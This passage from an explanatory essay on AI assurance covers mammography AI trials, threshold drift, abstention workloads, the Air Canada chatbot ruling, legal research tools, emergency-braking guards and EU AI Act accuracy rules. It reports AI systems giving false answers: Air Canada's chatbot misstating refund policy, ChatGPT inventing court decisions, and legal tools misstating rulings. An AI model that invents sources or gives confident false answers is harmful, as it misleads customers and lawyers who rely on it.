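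Newer devices abstain less often. Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports AEYE Health's announcement that its system gave a result for more than 99% of patients and caught 92–93% of cases. The system also works with a handheld camera.

### A risk score that assigns radiologists

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a different arrangement on about 106,000 women. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas. It never cleared a woman by itself, so its mistakes could affect patients only through a radiologist's decision.

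Half of the women, chosen at random, had AI-supported screening. It caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings after a normal result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 of these with AI support and 93 without it, along with 44% less reading for radiologists. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

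Like the confidence scores behind a statistical guarantee, the risk score only had to rank cases, so it didn't need to be calibrated. The trial also tested how the radiologists reacted to the scores and marks. Testing the software alone could not have shown whether a low score would make a radiologist careless.

An AI system's decision threshold can stop working even when the system still ranks cases well. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system alongside normal care at 12 British screening sites in 2023, without letting it affect any patient. They had set its thresholds with data from 2016. At the two screening services involved, the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system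 still ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as before. After about two weeks the researchers reset the thresholds, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

No single cause was identified, but new equipment may have contributed. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. A hospital that buys a new scanner may therefore need to recalibrate software that it hasn't changed.

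Excess recalls show up within days, but missed cancers take longer to detect. The six-week test included only 73 cancers found at screening, among 9,266 women, and some missed cancers take years to appear. Finding them in the older data took 39 months of follow-up. If a threshold had drifted the other way and cleared too many women, monitoring the recall rate would have given some warning, but confirming the harm could have taken years.

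### The staff needed for abstentions

Researchers often assign no penalty to abstaining. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), a study of models that judge scientific claims, gives the highest penalty to wrongly supporting a claim, a lower one to wrongly refuting a claim and none to abstaining. Those penalties alone would favour a system that never answers, so the study also compares systems at fixed levels of coverage. At a hospital or an airline, however, somebody has to handle every case the system doesn't answer.

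Kelly and colleagues calculated this work for British mammography, where two people also read each image and a panel arbitrates in some cases, such as disagreements. In a simulation, the AI system replaced the second reader, but mammograms it couldn't process still needed two people. The published totals imply that there were 8,985 of these out of about 125,000, or 7%.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
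|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reads | 249,916 | 133,943 |
| Arbitration reads | 7,740 | 12,408 |
| Total time, in ordinary reads | 288,616 | 195,983 |

Ordinary reads fell by 46%, but arbitration rose by 60% because the AI system and the human reader disagreed more often. Overall, reading time fell by 32%, counting each arbitration read as five ordinary ones. Some screening services let radiographers do ordinary reads but not arbitration. These services could save about a third of their reading time and still not have enough specialists for arbitration, who are the hardest staff for them to hire.

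An airline's staffing problem is worst when the system is under strain. Suppose that on a normal day the help desk gets 1,000 messages and passes 360 to clerks, who spend ten minutes on each. That is 60 hours of work, enough for eight clerks. A winter storm then triples the messages, and because many of them are unusual, the system abstains on 60%. The clerks now have 1,800 messages to answer, which is 300 hours of work, enough for 40 clerks. If the airline has only eight, most customers will wait days for an answer they needed before the next flight. Lowering the confidence threshold would shorten the queue, but the model's confidence is least reliable during such a surge.

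The two approaches differ in how quickly people can reduce this work. If a verified component abstains because the refund policy doesn't cover a five-hour delay, the policy's owner can add a rule, and the component can then settle every later case of that kind. A clerk's answer to one question helps a general model less directly, since developers need many such answers to retrain the model or justify a lower threshold. But adding rules works only for questions the owner has the authority to decide, such as what an airline pays for a delay, and not for questions of fact, such as whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer.

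### Air Canada and reasonable care

When Jake Moffatt claimed a refund because of the chatbot's false reply, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

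To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the reply was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent in making it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that the reliance caused a loss. None of these requirements sets a maximum error rate. Even if the airline had proved that its chatbot was right 99.9% of the time, its answer to Moffatt would still have been false, and the dispute would have been about whether the airline had taken reasonable care.

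Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. With a verified component, it could have produced the approved rules and the record of the check, and with a calibrated model, test results on bereavement questions and a schedule for repeating the tests. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. With a searchable log of the chatbot's answers, the airline could also have looked for other customers who had received the same advice.

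Showing a confidence level might affect whether it was reasonable for a customer to rely on an answer. Someone who books after reading "yes, 60%" has taken an obvious risk. But the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, so a small warning under a confident reply may not protect the company. As a small-claims decision, the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

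The 812.02 dollars Air Canada had to pay also indicates how cautious a refund chatbot should be. If a clerk's time costs 10 dollars per question, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold for answering at nearly 99%. Counting bad publicity and the staff time spent on claims would raise the threshold, while counting the many misled customers who never claim would lower it.

### Invented cases and misread cases

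Lawyers remain responsible for what they file, whichever tool they use. In 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A program can easily check whether a decision exists by looking it up in a database. A component that released only citations it had found there would have blocked the invented ones.

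Checking whether a real decision supports the argument is much harder. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University put more than 200 legal questions to research tools that draw on databases of real law. Lexis+ AI gave false or wrongly sourced answers to 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to 33%. Some answers cited real cases but misstated what the court had decided, or presented one side's argument as the court's ruling. The study tested 2024 versions, so its results are a poor guide to the error rates of tools built on late-2026 models.

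The same study shows why a law firm should ask how often a tool gives a complete answer as well as how often it gives a bad one. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave bad answers to about 17% of the questions, the same share as Lexis+ AI. But it failed to completely answer more than 60% of them, while Lexis+ AI answered 65% correctly. Of the answers each tool gave, about one in five from Lexis+ AI was bad, compared with more than two in five from Ask Practical Law AI.

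A law firm can use an imperfect tool if a lawyer reads every cited case before relying on it. The lawyer's time is part of the tool's cost, and confirming a correct citation takes almost as long as catching a wrong one. The tool saves time mostly by finding the cases. Checking a database to confirm that each case exists saves little reading, but it removes invented cases, the kind of error that has embarrassed lawyers most.

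### An emergency brake with a very small domain

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe two perspectives on using AI in systems such as aircraft and cars. The dependability perspective requires engineers to understand almost completely how a system works before they vouch for it, so they can't rely on a large neural network. The trustworthiness perspective holds that testing and analysis can justify some confidence in the network itself. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards dependability and propose surrounding the network with **assured guards**, simple conventional systems that can override it.

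One example of a guard is automatic emergency braking, which the United States will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a short set of equations determines when to brake. Engineers can give strong assurance for this system within a very small operating domain, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph." The guard has its own radar because, if it checked the car's plans against the neural network's picture of the road, it could approve a turn into a pedestrian the network had failed to see. Its conclusion would follow validly from a false premise, as when a policy checker approves a mistranslated message.

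A car on a highway can't abstain as safely as a help desk that declines to answer, because braking hard can cause a rear-end collision. The guard may also brake when the self-driving system is already steering around the obstacle, or brake hard when slowing down earlier would have been enough.

The harm from needless stops can grow as engineers add guards. As an invented example, suppose that a million hours of driving bring 10 real emergencies, all of which the guard handles, and 100 needless stops. If 2% of hard stops cause a rear-end collision, the guard prevents 10 crashes and causes about 2. If engineers add four more guards, for city traffic, junctions and other conditions, and leave all five active everywhere, the car could make 500 needless stops, 100 for each guard. Those stops would cause about 10 collisions, so the guards may do as much harm as good.

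One of the two remedies Bloomfield and Rushby suggest is a selector that switches off the guards that don't fit the current conditions. The selector would probably have to use machine learning, and because it is a kind of domain gate, its mistakes limit how reliable the whole system can be. Bloomfield and Rushby consider its task simple enough for testing to provide adequate assurance.

The other remedy is to put a second learned system, with a different and perhaps simpler model of the road, between the main system and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car hard at the last moment. The middle system could detect a possibly dangerous object much earlier and have the car change lanes.

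The engineers only have to show that the middle system reduces how often the brake has to act, which they can measure in ordinary test drives. They don't have to prove that the middle system is safe, because the brake is still there if it fails. This seems to be the paper's most useful idea for other fields. The learned component gets a job for which statistical evidence is enough, and proof of safety is required only for a component simple enough to be proven safe.

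The design works because engineers know what a car is for and can list what might go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't know where people will use it, and so can't anticipate specific hazards. They expect guards for such models to enforce only very general properties, such as obeying the law.

### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

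Retinal screening could rely on a trial partly because the permitted error rate was high. A few hundred patients were enough to show that the device caught more than 85% of cases. Aviation authorities expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no practical test can demonstrate a rate that low.

In 1993 two pairs of researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli in the United States and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in Britain, explained why. To show with 95% confidence that software fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure, by the same arithmetic that requires about 300 correct answers to support a 1% limit on errors. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or ten thousand identical computers 34 years. Engineers would also have to restart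 the test after any change to the software.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much a long run without failures really shows. If engineers start with no other information about the failure rate, and the software then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half, so software that has run perfectly for a million hours has only an even chance of running for another million without failing. Its chance of failing in a single hour of flight is about one in a million, a thousand times the target.

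Engineers would still need billions of hours of testing if they combined several separately written programs. If three programs each failed once in 1,000 hours, independently of one another, and the aircraft were in danger only when all three failed in the same hour, the combined rate would be one failure in a billion hours, and engineers could test each program in a few months. But programmers who work separately still tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so the programs may fail together, as may the layers of checks on a chatbot's answers. Showing that the programs almost never fail together would take the same billions of hours. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but say it is hard to show how much they help in a particular case.

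This is the best practical argument for proofs. A proof that a short braking program follows its specification covers every input, including those too rare for any test to include. It doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a billion for the whole car, because the radar can fail and the specification can omit something. But engineers can estimate a radar's failure rate from the many identical units already in use, and people can read a short specification. For a large neural network, nobody has a full specification or a practical method of proof, so the amount of testing limits what anyone can claim about it.

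Most uses of AI, including reading mammograms, don't need error rates as low as one in a billion. The mammography trial compared AI support with doctors who missed about a quarter of cancers. When people already do a task with a known and fairly high error rate, a large trial can show whether a new system does better.

### What the EU requires on accuracy, and from when

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets strict rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify whether the evidence should come from proofs or tests. Other articles require effective human oversight and automatic logs, so a high-risk system needs an audit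 trail under either approach.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include choosing job applicants and scoring people's credit. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as many medical devices.

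The classification depends on how a tool is used, not on its technology. A research tool that helps a judge interpret the law is on the list, while the same tool in a law firm generally isn't. An airline's refund chatbot isn't on the list either, so the law on misleading statements will probably matter more to the airline than Article 15.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. This gives some developers a reason to leave older systems unchanged. An older model that needs regular recalibration could lose this exemption if regulators count a new threshold, or a retrained model behind the same threshold, as a significant change.

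Some high-risk systems also need approval from an outside assessor, and the new regulation lets countries designate assessors for separate categories of technology. Expert systems and other symbolic AI form one category, conventional machine learning has several, and generative AI has its own. A company seeking this approval for a checker like Amazon's ARc, which uses both a solver and language models, would probably need an assessor qualified in both symbolic and generative AI.
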